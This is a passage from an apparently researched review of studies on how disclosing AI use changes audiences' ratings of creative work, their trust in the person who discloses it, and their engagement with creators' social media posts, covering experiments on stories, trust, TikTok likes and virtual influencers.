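Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments on creative writing between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that AI had written it and others that a person had. Labeling writing as AI-generated lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across about 27,000 participants, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Neither praising the AI's abilities nor giving it a name and a personality reliably reduced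 the penalty.

Two of the experiments compared first-person and third-person writing. People might mind AI more when a text uses "I", since no human has had the experience it describes. In one experiment, 1,342 people each rated one of six poems about impermanence, regret or memory. Whether the poem was in the first or third person seemed to affect how much the AI credit reduced enjoyment, but it didn't affect judgements of quality. A second analysis of the same data found no reliable difference even for enjoyment. The other experiment gave 2,753 people prose stories that were identical except for being in the first or third person. The AI credit lowered ratings throughout. It reduced enjoyment more for first-person stories, but that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and there was no such difference for judgements of creativity and quality.

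This is weak support for the idea that "I" makes things worse, at least in fiction. But readers know that the "I" of a short story may be invented, whereas viewers take a YouTuber's "I was wrong about this" as a statement about the YouTuber. Nobody in these experiments read anything comparable to that.

A later experiment is more relevant to the third position. Raj and colleagues took five prize-winning stories by human authors and told 1,572 readers that their story was written by a person, by AI, or by a person using AI. Crediting AI alone lowered the stories' ratings by 0.393 points, and crediting a person using AI lowered them almost as much, by 0.390. This is discouraging for creators who hope that saying "I only used it to help" will satisfy people. However, the description didn't say what the person had used AI for, and readers may have imagined someone pressing a button and tidying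 the result. A more specific disclosure, such as "I used it to find papers", might do better.

Whenever the researchers asked how authentic the writing seemed, the answers statistically accounted for the penalty. People who learned of the AI found the text less authentic, and people who found it less authentic liked it less. That fits Green's case, but the researchers didn't vary perceived authenticity independently, so readers may have called a text inauthentic because they already liked it less.

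The penalty is also modest and may not affect what people do. In one experiment, 864 readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the AI credit made no detectable difference to whether they did. An early paper by the same three researchers, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported no meaningful effect of disclosure, but Raj withdrew it in June 2024.

### How much AI is too much?

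Creators can usually choose how much AI to use. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested how disclosing different amounts changed 261 people's impressions of an author. The participants, all in Japan, each read four texts from a set that included an apology, a diary entry, a news report and a passage from a novel, and rated the author of each. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and had them rate the author again. The percentages ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, but they were invented, since a language model had written every text.

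Across 990 pairs of ratings, opinions of the author fell further as the percentage rose. Readers found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, and were less interested in future contact. Trust fell nearly twice as steeply as perceived competence. Ratings of trust, caring and likeability fell further for letters to friends, including thanks and encouragement to someone in hospital, than for factual descriptions, but ratings of competence fell less. Readers seem to have thought that the letter writers were able to write for themselves but didn't care enough to do so.

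The readers' comments were more favourable than the averages. The most common theme, in 183 of 929 comments, was that AI had played an appropriate supporting role. About two-thirds of those comments concerned texts with less than half attributed to AI. The most common complaint, in 144 comments, was that the author seemed less credible or expert. One reader, who had been told that AI was responsible for 30% of a text, thought it had supplied most of the reasoning and wanted writers to use AI only to make their wording clearer. Green's old rule was nearly the opposite, allowing ChatGPT for research but not for wording. Another reader thought AI was a very effective way to find specialised information but couldn't tell whether the author had checked it.

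People who knew more about AI were more tolerant. This agrees with Schilke and Reimann's finding that people with a favourable view of AI lose less trust in someone who admits using it. Some readers also thought better of the author when they learned that AI had written none of the text. Creators who work without AI might therefore benefit from saying so, if people believe them.

The study has two weaknesses for our purposes. Participants rated an author again right after being told about AI, which more or less prompted them to change their minds. The phrase "generated or edited" also combines two uses of AI that Green and Boykis distinguish, so the results can't show whether readers would accept 30% editing more readily than 30% generation.

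### When readers want to be told

Fang and colleagues came closer to that question by describing how a writer had used AI. They asked each of 727 people in the United States to imagine one situation, as either the reader or the writer, and say whether the AI use needed to be disclosed. The situations varied in four ways: whether the writer could have done the work without AI, how much effort they made, whether they steered the AI towards their own plan, and how much of its output they used directly.

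The writer's effort made no detectable difference to whether readers thought disclosure was necessary, although people often value work more when they think it took longer. It also didn't matter whether the text was meant to teach, entertain or help someone assess the writer. Readers cared most about whether the writer directed the AI. If the writer did so with a clear plan, the odds that a reader would call disclosure necessary fell by about 70%. The odds roughly halved if the writer could have produced something similar alone, and rose to about two and a half times as high if the writer used the AI's text almost unchanged.

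When the writer had let the AI lead, the odds of thinking disclosure necessary were 80% lower for someone in the writer's place than for a reader. The gap almost disappeared when the writer had steered. Writers therefore felt the least need to disclose when readers most wanted to know. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may take too much credit for work they do with AI. They also cite Draxler and co-authors, who found that writers are less likely to acknowledge help from AI than from a person.

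Participants answered yes or no about imaginary situations, and nobody risked losing a subscriber by saying yes. Fang and colleagues think the real gap between readers and writers may be wider, because some people in the writer's place may have said yes to seem honest.

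## Trust in a person who admits using AI

Creators who admit using AI usually hope to get some credit for honesty. Their audience may well give them that credit and still trust them less. We can learn little about this trust from ratings of a story or poem, because readers can keep or stop relying on an author whether or not they like the text.

### Ability, goodwill and honesty

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. Someone who buys a camera on a YouTuber's recommendation trusts the YouTuber in this sense, because the buyer loses money if the recommendation is bad, whereas laughing at the YouTuber's jokes carries no such risk. Three beliefs make people more willing to take the risk: that the other person can do the job (ability), means well by them (goodwill, which the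 paper calls benevolence), and is honest and principled (integrity).

Admitting AI use should make a creator seem more honest, since they could have kept quiet. It can also make them seem less able, because viewers no longer know how much of a good script to credit to them, although some may decide that a person who uses the tools well can do more. Viewers will doubt the creator's goodwill if they feel that the creator took a shortcut with something made for them. Ability is unlikely to be the main problem in personal writing, since Nakano and colleagues found that trust fell more than perceived competence.

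The net effect of admitting AI use on trust should depend on what people rely on the creator for. A plumber who explains how to unblock a sink needs viewers to trust his ability, while a skin cream reviewer needs them to trust her honesty.

### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, have done the most extensive work on this subject. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments comparing people who disclosed AI use with people who did not. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed it. The participants were students, hiring managers, legal analysts and members of the public. The people they judged included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and creative workers, and some experiments concerned organisations such as investment funds. *I Use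 AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, the two researchers' article for the Mexican business school EGADE, lists tasks ranging from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing graphics.

Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the effect sizes. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The designer is the closest of the three to a creator. These percentages come from a questionnaire, so the 20% drop doesn't mean that a fifth of the clients would have hired someone else.

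Sources give different figures for how many people took part. Ober says more than 5,000, and so do the researchers in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, gives more than 3,000. Both could be literally true, but the researchers' own figure is the better one to use.

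The grading experiment also included a professor who had used a teaching assistant, according to a lecturer's reading notes on the paper (Glessmer (2025), in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on "The transparency dilemma"*). Students trusted the professor who used AI less than the one who used an assistant, so delegating the work can't fully explain the lower trust. This weakens the comparison between ChatGPT and a television presenter's researcher, because audiences that accept help from a person may still object to the same help from software.

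Glessmer also quotes a finding that people trusted someone who used AI for a task even less than they trusted an AI system doing the same task alone. General distrust of AI can't explain this, because people would then have trusted the AI system working alone the least. Schilke and Reimann attribute the result to confusion about roles, since it is hard to tell who did what when a person and an AI system share a task.

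The disclosure penalty may not be quite as universal as 13 results out of 13 suggest. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites research on advertising in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. It also notes that all the disclosure experiments it reviews used American, Dutch or British samples. But Nakano's Japanese readers reacted in much the same way, so the penalty isn't confined to those countries.

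### Conduct that doesn't fit the norm

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is desirable, proper or appropriate in its setting. People still expect a human to do most writing, judging and designing. When someone says that AI did part of it, others notice the departure and wonder what else this person does differently, so relying on that person seems riskier. These doubts don't arise if the person never mentions AI, because others still assume a human did the work.

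Legitimacy is separate from honesty, since a person can be completely honest about a practice that others consider improper. Following the rules earns very little trust, because everyone is supposed to follow them, but breaking them loses a lot. That would explain why the trust people gain by admitting they used AI doesn't make up for the trust they lose for having used it. Schilke told Ober that "there's a trade-off" between the two.

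In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) divided legitimacy into more specific judgements: whether the practice seems typical, and whether the person seems committed to the work and authentic. They use "authentic" to mean sincere and true to one's own values, which is close to Trilling's sincerity and unrelated to whose voice or face is on the screen.

The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of the 130, 76 thought this was socially inappropriate in some way and explained why in writing. They called the practice unusual, accused the acquaintance of "taking the easy route" and worried that it was insincere. Their answers matched the researchers' categories well, but a good match was likely because the questionnaire had defined each category before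 asking about it. The other 54 people (42%) had no such concern. Trust can therefore fall on average even when a large minority don't mind the use of AI.

In the experiment that followed, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing one of their colleagues. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. The others saw a loading symbol and no mention of AI. Participants then said, among other things, whether they would give the director an important task without being able to check on him, a fair measure of willingness to rely on someone. Average trust was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. A second experiment with the same design produced the same pattern.

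A dismissal letter is an extreme case because people think that, like an apology, it should be written personally. An AI-drafted notice about parking would probably have reduced trust in the director less. The evidence for why trust fell is also weaker than the evidence that it fell. Participants who found the director's methods atypical tended to see him as less committed and less authentic, and to trust him less. But the researchers measured these opinions without varying them, so the distrust may have come first.

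If legitimacy is the right explanation, the penalty should depend on what people think AI is for in a given setting, and there are hints that it does. Viewers interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) approved of AI that let filmmakers with little money attempt something ambitious, and one said they still trusted a substantial piece of AI-assisted writing despite its explicit AI label. With news, the same viewers worried mainly about fabrication. This evidence comes from a handful of interviews, but it suggests that audiences will respond better to a creator who uses AI to do something otherwise impossible than to one who uses it to save time.

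### Softer wording, compulsory disclosure and exposure

Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler wordings of the disclosure, in which the person said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust still fell each time. The proofreading result counts against Boykis's comparison with a spelling checker, although trust could still fall less over proofreading than over a whole script.

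Making disclosure compulsory did not remove the penalty either. The audience still learns that AI was involved, and the person disclosing it loses the credit for volunteering the information. A rule could plausibly help in one way, because complying with it isn't a confession.

More surprisingly, disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people already knew about it, so the penalty can't come only from learning that AI was used. Schilke and Reimann think that reassuring people about a practice draws their attention to it and makes them ask whether it needed defending. Many viewers will have reacted this way to a creator's long statement about a controversy that was new to them.

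Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed a person's AI use, for example after running the work through detection software, and second furthest when the person disclosed it. In both cases the person had used AI, so the difference in trust is the best sign in this research that honesty helps preserve it. This doesn't settle whether a creator is better off disclosing, because some people who keep quiet are never caught.

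### AI-generated profile pictures

The research above concerns people who used AI for their work. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to cloning, using AI to produce a flattering picture of yourself. They collected professional stock photographs of 12 people and used Remini, an app that learns a person's face from at least eight photos, to generate an entirely new portrait of each one.

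In December 2023, 817 US adults each rated three of these portraits. Some people saw real photographs and others saw AI-generated ones. Separately, the caption either said that an AI tool had generated the image from real photos of the person or credited a photography company. The captions were false for about half the participants, so the researchers could separate the effect of the picture from the effect of what people believed about it. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which guards against selective reporting.

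The table gives the average change in points caused by each factor. People rated quality on a scale of 1 to 7 and the person on a scale of 1 to 9.

| What people rated | Effect of an AI-generated picture | Effect of an AI caption |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the picture | +0.21 | −0.15 |
| Social attractiveness of the person | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Trustworthiness of the person | +0.12 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

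People thought the AI portraits were slightly better pictures than the professional photographs, but a caption saying they were AI-generated removed most of that advantage. Neither the AI picture nor the caption reliably changed what people thought of the person. The trustworthiness score combined words about ability, such as "competent", with words about honesty. When Long and colleagues separated the two, the caption had no detectable effect on either, so admitting AI use didn't seem to make a person look more honest. People may not have distinguished ability from honesty at all, since those who rated a face as competent nearly always rated it as honest too.

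The study could easily have missed a small effect on trust in the person. The researchers calculated that it had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a 0.3-point change in trustworthiness, and less than an even chance of detecting a 0.2-point change. But a fall as large as the graphic designer's 20% would have been obvious.

Two differences may explain why the designer lost so much trust and the people in the portraits lost almost none. First, nobody in the portrait study admitted using AI, because the caption came from the survey and not from the person pictured. Second, people expect designers to do their own designing, but they don't expect anyone to take their own professional portrait, and in the portraits the AI had replaced the photographer. This is somewhat reassuring for a creator who uses an AI portrait on a channel page or a thumbnail. But we can't infer from these results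 how viewers would respond to a video of a cloned creator talking to the camera, where the AI has replaced the creator's own performance.

### Trust in the writer and trust in the text

Rae's *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), a study of written posts, found almost the reverse. Its 1,641 participants each read three similar short pieces of news, travel writing, health advice or jokes. Humans had written all the pieces, but one was labelled as the work of a human, one as the work of a human with AI assistance and one as the work of an AI.

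The labels made no difference to how original, trustworthy or well presented people found the content. But people thought a creator who used AI was less qualified and had put in less effort, and they were less satisfied. Rae had expected the label to matter most for news and least for jokes, but these effects were much the same in every category. Rae concluded that telling people about AI may do little to help them judge content and may damage the relationship between creators and followers. The second conclusion is an extrapolation, because the creators in the experiment had no followers. The first is a problem for anyone who supports disclosure on the grounds that it helps audiences decide what to believe.

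When a creator admits using AI, viewers can think less of the creator and still trust the video. A science channel might keep its reputation for accuracy, for example, while its presenter loses some of the respect that leads people to buy their books or follow their recommendations.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict most of this research. In the study, 69 people with expertise in machine learning rated summaries of research papers. Each summary was the original by the paper's researchers, a version of it edited by a language model, or one the model wrote from the full paper. Half the participants were told which kind they were reading, and the other half had to guess. On a scale from −2 to +2, trust in the edited summaries averaged 0.83 among those who were told and 0.28 among those who guessed. When people compared all three versions knowing where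 each came from, 55% preferred the edited one.

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in summaries written entirely by AI, but their figures show a rise of only 0.03, from 0.51 to 0.54. Trust rose much more for summaries that a person wrote and AI edited. It also rose much more for summaries written entirely by a person, from 0.38 to 0.78. Disclosing where a summary came from therefore made a clear difference only when a person had written it.

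The comparison also differs from Schilke and Reimann's. Their participants judged a person who had said nothing about AI, and most would have assumed that a human did the work. Akpinar's comparison asked people to look for signs of AI, and their written comments show them hunting for odd phrases instead of assessing the research. People may trust someone who discloses AI use more than someone they suspect of it, but less than someone they never suspected. A creator whose fans already argue about whether ChatGPT wrote a script is closer to Akpinar's experiment, although its participants rated a text and the research behind it, and may have felt differently about the author.

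### People who already use AI

In *The transparency dilemma*, people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate penalised disclosure less, but they still penalised it. Neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it made a difference. In their article for EGADE, Schilke and Reimann call this a form of interpersonal hypocrisy, because people criticise others for doing what they do themselves. Another explanation may be that people who use ChatGPT every day know how little work an AI-written script can take.

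Long and colleagues found that people who said they knew a lot about how AI works reacted better to an AI caption and thought better of the person in the picture. Those who said they knew little reacted worse to the caption and thought less of the person. These opposite reactions partly cancelled out, which may be one reason the average effect on the person was so small. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they measured knowledge with a single question after people had seen the pictures. The favourable reaction also appeared only when AI had really made the picture, not when a real photograph had an AI caption, which suggests that knowledge did not simply make people more relaxed about the caption.

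In an early paper, since withdrawn, Raj and colleagues found marginal signs that people familiar with tools such as ChatGPT penalised first-person poems less. Akpinar's readers had all used language models, and 16 of the 69 worked for the same company as the researchers. About 39% of these readers welcomed AI but firmly supported disclosure, 35% were enthusiastic but disliked the idea of always having to disclose, and 26% were sceptical of what the models can do.

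Attitudes seem to matter more than experience. People who say they know a lot about AI probably often like it, which would explain why Long's question detected something that Schilke and Reimann's measures of familiarity and use did not. Knowing how viewers feel about ChatGPT may therefore be more useful to a creator than knowing how many use it. A channel that reviews new software can expect to lose less trust by admitting it uses AI than one about hand embroidery, even if both audiences use chatbots every day.

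### Strangers and years of goodwill

Nearly everyone in these experiments was judging a stranger. Schilke and Reimann describe their follow-up as a study of "swift trust", the kind people form in a first encounter. They leave open whether the results apply to established relationships and name creative content as one of the areas still to test.

There is a good argument that a well-known creator would lose less trust by admitting AI use. When participants know only two things about a manager, and one is that he used ChatGPT to dismiss someone, that fact is bound to affect their opinion of him strongly. A viewer who has watched 300 of a creator's videos has seen her correct mistakes, turn down bad sponsors and get things right, so one admission should change that viewer's opinion much less. People with a strong parasocial connection may also look for a charitable explanation, as they would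 for a friend.

But longtime viewers also have more to reconsider when they learn that a creator used AI. They may start wondering about several years of videos, as some of Hank Green's fans did, rather than a single text by a stranger. Their expectations are also firmer, often because the creator has encouraged them, as Green had by criticising AI.

The closest evidence on existing relationships comes from Choudhury's experiment with a chief executive's own employees, who found answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them. Knowing the chief executive did not prevent this. But employees don't choose their chief executive, and finding an answer less helpful is milder than losing trust in the person. A creator could run a much better test by showing the same admission of using AI to long-standing subscribers and to people who had never seen the channel, and asking both groups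 before and after whether they would act on the creator's advice.

### Whether the penalty will fade

Schilke and Reimann's theory predicts that the disclosure penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. They argue that people question a person's commitment and sincerity only after noticing that a practice is unusual. Once AI use no longer seems unusual, people may never ask those questions, even if they would have had objections.

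Widespread AI use may not reduce the trust penalty for admitting it, because what counts as normal depends on what people see others doing openly, and the penalty gives users a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann cite a global survey of 13,000 people in which about half had used AI at work. If most users say nothing, each admission can still sound like an exception even when AI use is very common.

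The penalty is older than modern chatbots. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an earlier experiment in which people preferred news articles described as human-written to identical ones described as computer-written. It also describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written content when they believe it is mixed in with human work, as it roughly is on YouTube now. If the mixture causes the distrust, the penalty could get worse for as long as viewers expect some creators to write their own scripts and can't tell which ones do.

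The trust penalty for admitting AI use will probably fade faster for some uses than for others. Viewers could come to see dubbing in a cloned voice as routine, like subtitles, because few of them expected a Spanish cook to record her own English version. But viewers who watch a video diary to learn how someone's week went would still have reason to doubt that an AI-written one came from that person, even if half of all diarists used AI.

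## How disclosure changes engagement and the sense of connection

Creators who disclose AI use have to think about engagement as well as trust, because one can change without the other. A viewer who learns that AI wrote a video diary may trust the diarist less but keep watching, or trust the diarist as much as before but stop liking the videos. Engagement means the viewer actions a platform can count, such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing or clicking a link. Researchers can't observe these actions in most experiments, so they ask people how likely they would be to take them.

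### Likes, views and bonds

A view often begins without the viewer choosing the video, because the app plays the next one automatically. Curiosity or anger can keep people watching as well as affection. A like is a small, deliberate sign of approval, but many devoted viewers never leave one. Comment and share counts show that people reacted, but not how. For example, viewers who wrote to point out that Janie's dresser had gained a drawer were counted as engaged.

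Parasocial connection is a feeling, so platforms can't count it and researchers have to ask audiences about it. It can weaken while views rise, for instance if people keep returning to check whether the presenter is a clone, or hold steady while views fall, if the recommendation system stops showing the channel to new viewers. Advertising income depends on views, whereas subscription income depends much more on connection. A creator who loses 7% of their likes might therefore lose very little income, or a lot if the people who stopped liking their videos were about to cancel their subscriptions.

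### A million TikTok posts

A 2026 study in the *Journal of Consumer Research* by Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully of the University of Southern California is the most thorough so far on how disclosure affects creators' posts. It used a change in TikTok's rules. According to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, TikTok began asking creators to disclose AI-generated content and gave them a switch to turn on for any post that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited. An early version of the study, *Made with AI* (2024), compared audience responses to posts from before and after TikTok made disclosure mandatory.

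Posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, and about 7% less engagement overall, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, from the marketing newsletter Science Says. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts.

These figures are hard to interpret because creators chose which posts to disclose. Creators who turn to AI when short of time or ideas will mostly disclose weaker posts, which would have attracted fewer likes anyway. Comparing posts by the same creator doesn't solve this, because the quality of each creator's posts also varies. But if creators didn't disclose the posts they thought would cause the most trouble, the true penalty is larger than 7%.

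TikTok's recommendation system may also have caused some of the drop in likes by showing AI posts to fewer people, as the Chinese platform in Shi and colleagues' study did.

Carney and colleagues therefore also ran eight preregistered experiments. The researchers decided who saw a disclosure, so creators' choices couldn't distort the comparison. Disclosure reduced engagement in these experiments too. People who saw a disclosure thought the creator had put in 15.6% less effort, and they felt 14.5% less connected to the creator.

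The experiments make it much more likely that disclosure caused at least some of the fall on TikTok, but they don't confirm its size. Participants were recruited online and had presumably never come across these creators, so the experiments measured how disclosure affects a first impression rather than the bond a viewer forms over years. Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, an article by a public relations agency, mentions research in which a brand's existing followers resisted the negative effects of disclosure better than people new to the brand. If creators' followers do the same, disclosure mainly reduces the number of new viewers a creator gains. This would affect an established channel slowly but would be a serious problem for someone trying to build an audience.

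### From a disclosure to a missing like

Carney and colleagues explain that engagement falls because viewers who see the disclosure infer that the creator made less effort, and so feel less connected to the creator. They found that concerns about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI did not account for the fall. Their explanation fits Rae's study of written posts, in which labels lowered people's opinion of the creator's effort but not their opinion of the content.

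The evidence is strongest for the first step, in which disclosure lowers perceived effort. The researchers controlled who saw a disclosure, and those who saw one thought less effort had gone into the content.

They also tested the link between perceived effort and connection by changing which tool the disclosure named. According to Sherlock Comms, people perceived more effort when the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters than when it used a generic AI label, and the difference in parasocial connection disappeared. Science Says reports that the loss of engagement disappeared too. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed perceived effort directly.

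But naming Photoshop changes more than the perceived effort. Photoshop's filters mostly alter an existing picture, so the disclosure also implies that the creator took or made the original. Some people may not have realised that a neural filter is AI. Participants may have felt closer to the creator because more of the post seemed to be the creator's own work, regardless of how hard that work was. To test the effect of effort separately, researchers could name the same image generator each time and vary only whether the creator is said to have spent two minutes or two days with it. Science Says advises creators to mention how long they spent on a visual, which is a reasonable guess, but the Photoshop result doesn't show that it works.

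The evidence for the last link, from connection to engagement, appears to be only correlational. People who felt less connected to the creator were also less inclined to engage. But someone who doesn't enjoy a post will probably report both, and people may decide that they feel distant from a creator because they didn't want to click "like". Researchers would struggle to vary connection without changing anything else. They could have some participants follow an unfamiliar creator for a month before showing them the disclosure, though hardly anyone runs experiments that long.

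A working version, *Made with AI* (2025), reported six experiments and said that disclosures weakened the connection "by signaling reduced effort from the creator". The published version reports eight and is more cautious, saying that perceived effort drives the loss of connection "in part". The difference matters for the presence argument. If effort explained the whole loss, creators could win viewers back by showing how hard they had worked with the AI. But careful prompting won't restore any part of the connection that was lost because viewers felt the person wasn't there.

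Research on advertising gives the effort explanation some independent support. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice analysed eight studies, using experiments and data from Meta. People took AI disclosure as a sign of a low-effort advert, and the share who clicked fell by 2.23 percentage points. These adverts must have started with a higher click rate than many online adverts, which get clicks from only one or two viewers in a hundred. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advert stressed the efficiency of machines. This fits the effort explanation, since people who buy a hand-thrown bowl are paying partly for somebody's work. The fashion house Valentino had the same problem in late 2025, when followers objected that its openly AI-generated handbag campaign clashed with the craft they associated with the brand.

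Patil and Rice found that people who saw the adverts also inferred that the product was poor, whereas Carney and colleagues found that worries about quality didn't explain the fall. This may be because people were judging different things. A TikTok viewer has already seen the whole post, but a shopper can't examine the bowl through the screen and has to look for clues to its quality, much as the people in Kruger's experiment relied more on how many hours the work had taken when the picture of the armour was blurry.

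### An advertising experiment with 1.8 million people

Wang, Jung and Bapna avoided the main weakness of the TikTok data by running a randomised experiment on real consumers. In *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, they showed more than 1.8 million people promotional content featuring virtual influencers, varying how human the influencer looked and whether the content disclosed that the influencer was AI.

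Influencers who looked more human attracted more engagement. Disclosure reduced clicks on the link and the number of people who watched a video for at least three seconds. Both drops were larger when the influencer looked very realistic.

The researchers then ran an online experiment to find out why, and concluded that disclosure violated people's expectations. People who have taken a lifelike face for a real woman are unpleasantly surprised to learn that she is a virtual influencer, whereas nobody expects a cartoonish figure to be a person. This explanation doesn't involve effort, though effort may still matter for human creators, who can disappoint viewers by working less hard than they appeared to.

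Among people who already had experience with virtual influencers, disclosed influencers who looked very realistic got more engagement than disclosed influencers who looked less human. Wang, Jung and Bapna describe this as a reversal of the negative effect, but because both kinds of influencer were disclosed, the comparison doesn't show that disclosure itself increased engagement. It does suggest that people who know about virtual influencers can enjoy a realistic one without feeling tricked.

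It also doesn't follow that everyone will come to accept virtual influencers with more exposure. The people with experience of them had mostly chosen it, and anyone who found them creepy would have scrolled past. A fairer test would be to show virtual influencers to a random group for several weeks and then measure how the group responds to disclosure.

Audiences can form some kind of bond with an invented persona they know to be artificial, as Neuro-sama's fans have. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study in which people who knew an influencer was AI-generated still responded to her as they might to a person. One of the researchers said this showed in "whether they liked her, trusted her, or felt that she understood them". Disclosure means something different for a human creator, because viewers learn that they were getting less of a real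 person than they thought. SheerLux, a fashion magazine with human staff, announced its new AI avatars in a video that got about half the magazine's usual engagement, according to Science Says. This is only one post, but it is an unusually direct example of an existing audience encountering AI personas.

### Sunsets and product features

Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer looked more closely at the kind of post and the amount of AI in two online experiments for *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026). The experiments had 325 and 371 participants, whose average age was 35. They viewed Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some profiles appealed to the emotions and others gave information. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, Sørensen gives the examples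 of a travel influencer's beautiful sunset for emotional content and a post explaining a product's features for factual content.

The table shows roughly how far emotional engagement, meaning how people felt about the content, fell below its level for posts labelled as human-created.

| Kind of post | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
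| Factual | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

People were also less willing to like or share the labelled posts. Their willingness fell nearly as much for an emotional post that AI had only enhanced as for a factual post that AI had made from scratch, so a creator can't judge the risk from the amount of AI alone.

Wessel told Sørensen that "the social contract is strongest" for emotional content, because users expect a real person behind it. He thinks they are already used to getting facts from chatbots. The emotional posts may also have done worse partly because AI made them inaccurate. An AI-generated sunset misleads people about whether the influencer was on that beach, while an AI-generated picture of a product's features can still be correct. The researchers could test this with emotional posts that make no claim about an event, such as an illustrated poem about grief.

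These falls are much larger than the 7% on TikTok, but the two studies measured different things. The Copenhagen figures come from a questionnaire about feelings, and people may feel much less warmly about a post but still give it a like. The experiment also showed everyone the label, whereas Wessel says that many platforms make theirs easy to overlook. If only a third of TikTok's users noticed the disclosure, an average fall of 7% would mean a fall of about 21% among those who did.

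The Copenhagen participants also made a tougher comparison, between AI labels and a label that credited a human, whereas Carney and colleagues compared disclosed posts with posts that carried no disclosure. If people respond better to a post because it says a human made it, part of the gap is a bonus for the human label rather than a penalty for the AI label. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human-made, AI-generated and unlabelled conditions in an experiment with 618 users of short-video apps. That design can separate the bonus from the penalty, but the study measured perceived effort and whether people would try to steer their feeds, not likes.

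The Copenhagen researchers also tried showing the label after people had seen an emotional post. For AI-enhanced posts, this reduced the loss by about 13 points, roughly half. For fully AI-generated posts it made no difference, and Wessel suspects that people felt deceived. Many viewers leave a video before it ends, so if a creator applied this finding by mentioning light editing only at the end, those viewers would never hear the disclosure. A creator who counted on that would not really be disclosing the editing.

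### Two experiments in which people kept watching

Not every study finds that disclosure reduces engagement. Hao Chen, Pingping Wang and Shuaikang Hao recruited 479 people through a Chinese survey platform and showed them a screenshot of a TikTok video introducing a product. For half of them, a headline at the top labeled the content as AI-generated. Lau reports in *This Video Was Made by AI* that disclosure made people more willing to engage with the video, even though they thought its quality was lower. Disclosure improved the opinion of quality among people who considered AI highly capable.

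A screenshot is a poor substitute for a video, and a product introduction gives viewers little reason to care who made it. It is also unclear how much willingness to engage rose overall. In the researchers' statistical model, disclosure raised it directly but also lowered it by reducing perceived quality. Lau writes that the fall in perceived quality was strong enough to counteract people's initial excitement.

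In *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026) showed 720 participants aged 18 to 24 an AI-generated weather report with or without an AI label. They chose the clip because only 17.3% of an earlier group recognised it as AI-generated. The label made participants see more risk in the video and trust it less, which lowered their intention to keep watching by 0.553 points on a seven-point scale. But the label also directly raised that intention by 0.883 points. Together, these effects amount to a net rise of about a third of a point.

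Xiao and colleagues attribute the direct rise to curiosity and novelty, but they didn't measure curiosity. The "direct effect" is whatever their measures of risk and trust didn't explain, and curiosity is only one candidate. It is a plausible one, because a dull forecast becomes more interesting once viewers learn that the presenter isn't real and start looking for flaws.

The study measured whether people intended to keep watching short videos, and whether they would rather do that than something else, such as watching television. This measure is also less useful to a creator than it sounds, because a viewer who says yes may swipe straight on to someone else's video. That would benefit TikTok but not the person who made the weather report.

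In this experiment, the label reduced trust about twice as much among participants who rated their own AI literacy as high as among those who rated it as low. Among Nakano's Japanese readers, by contrast, those who knew more about AI were more tolerant. A weather report is supposed to be true, so someone who knows how AI makes things up has a specific reason to doubt a labelled one, but may see nothing wrong with using AI to polish a letter.

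### A platform where labelled AI videos did better

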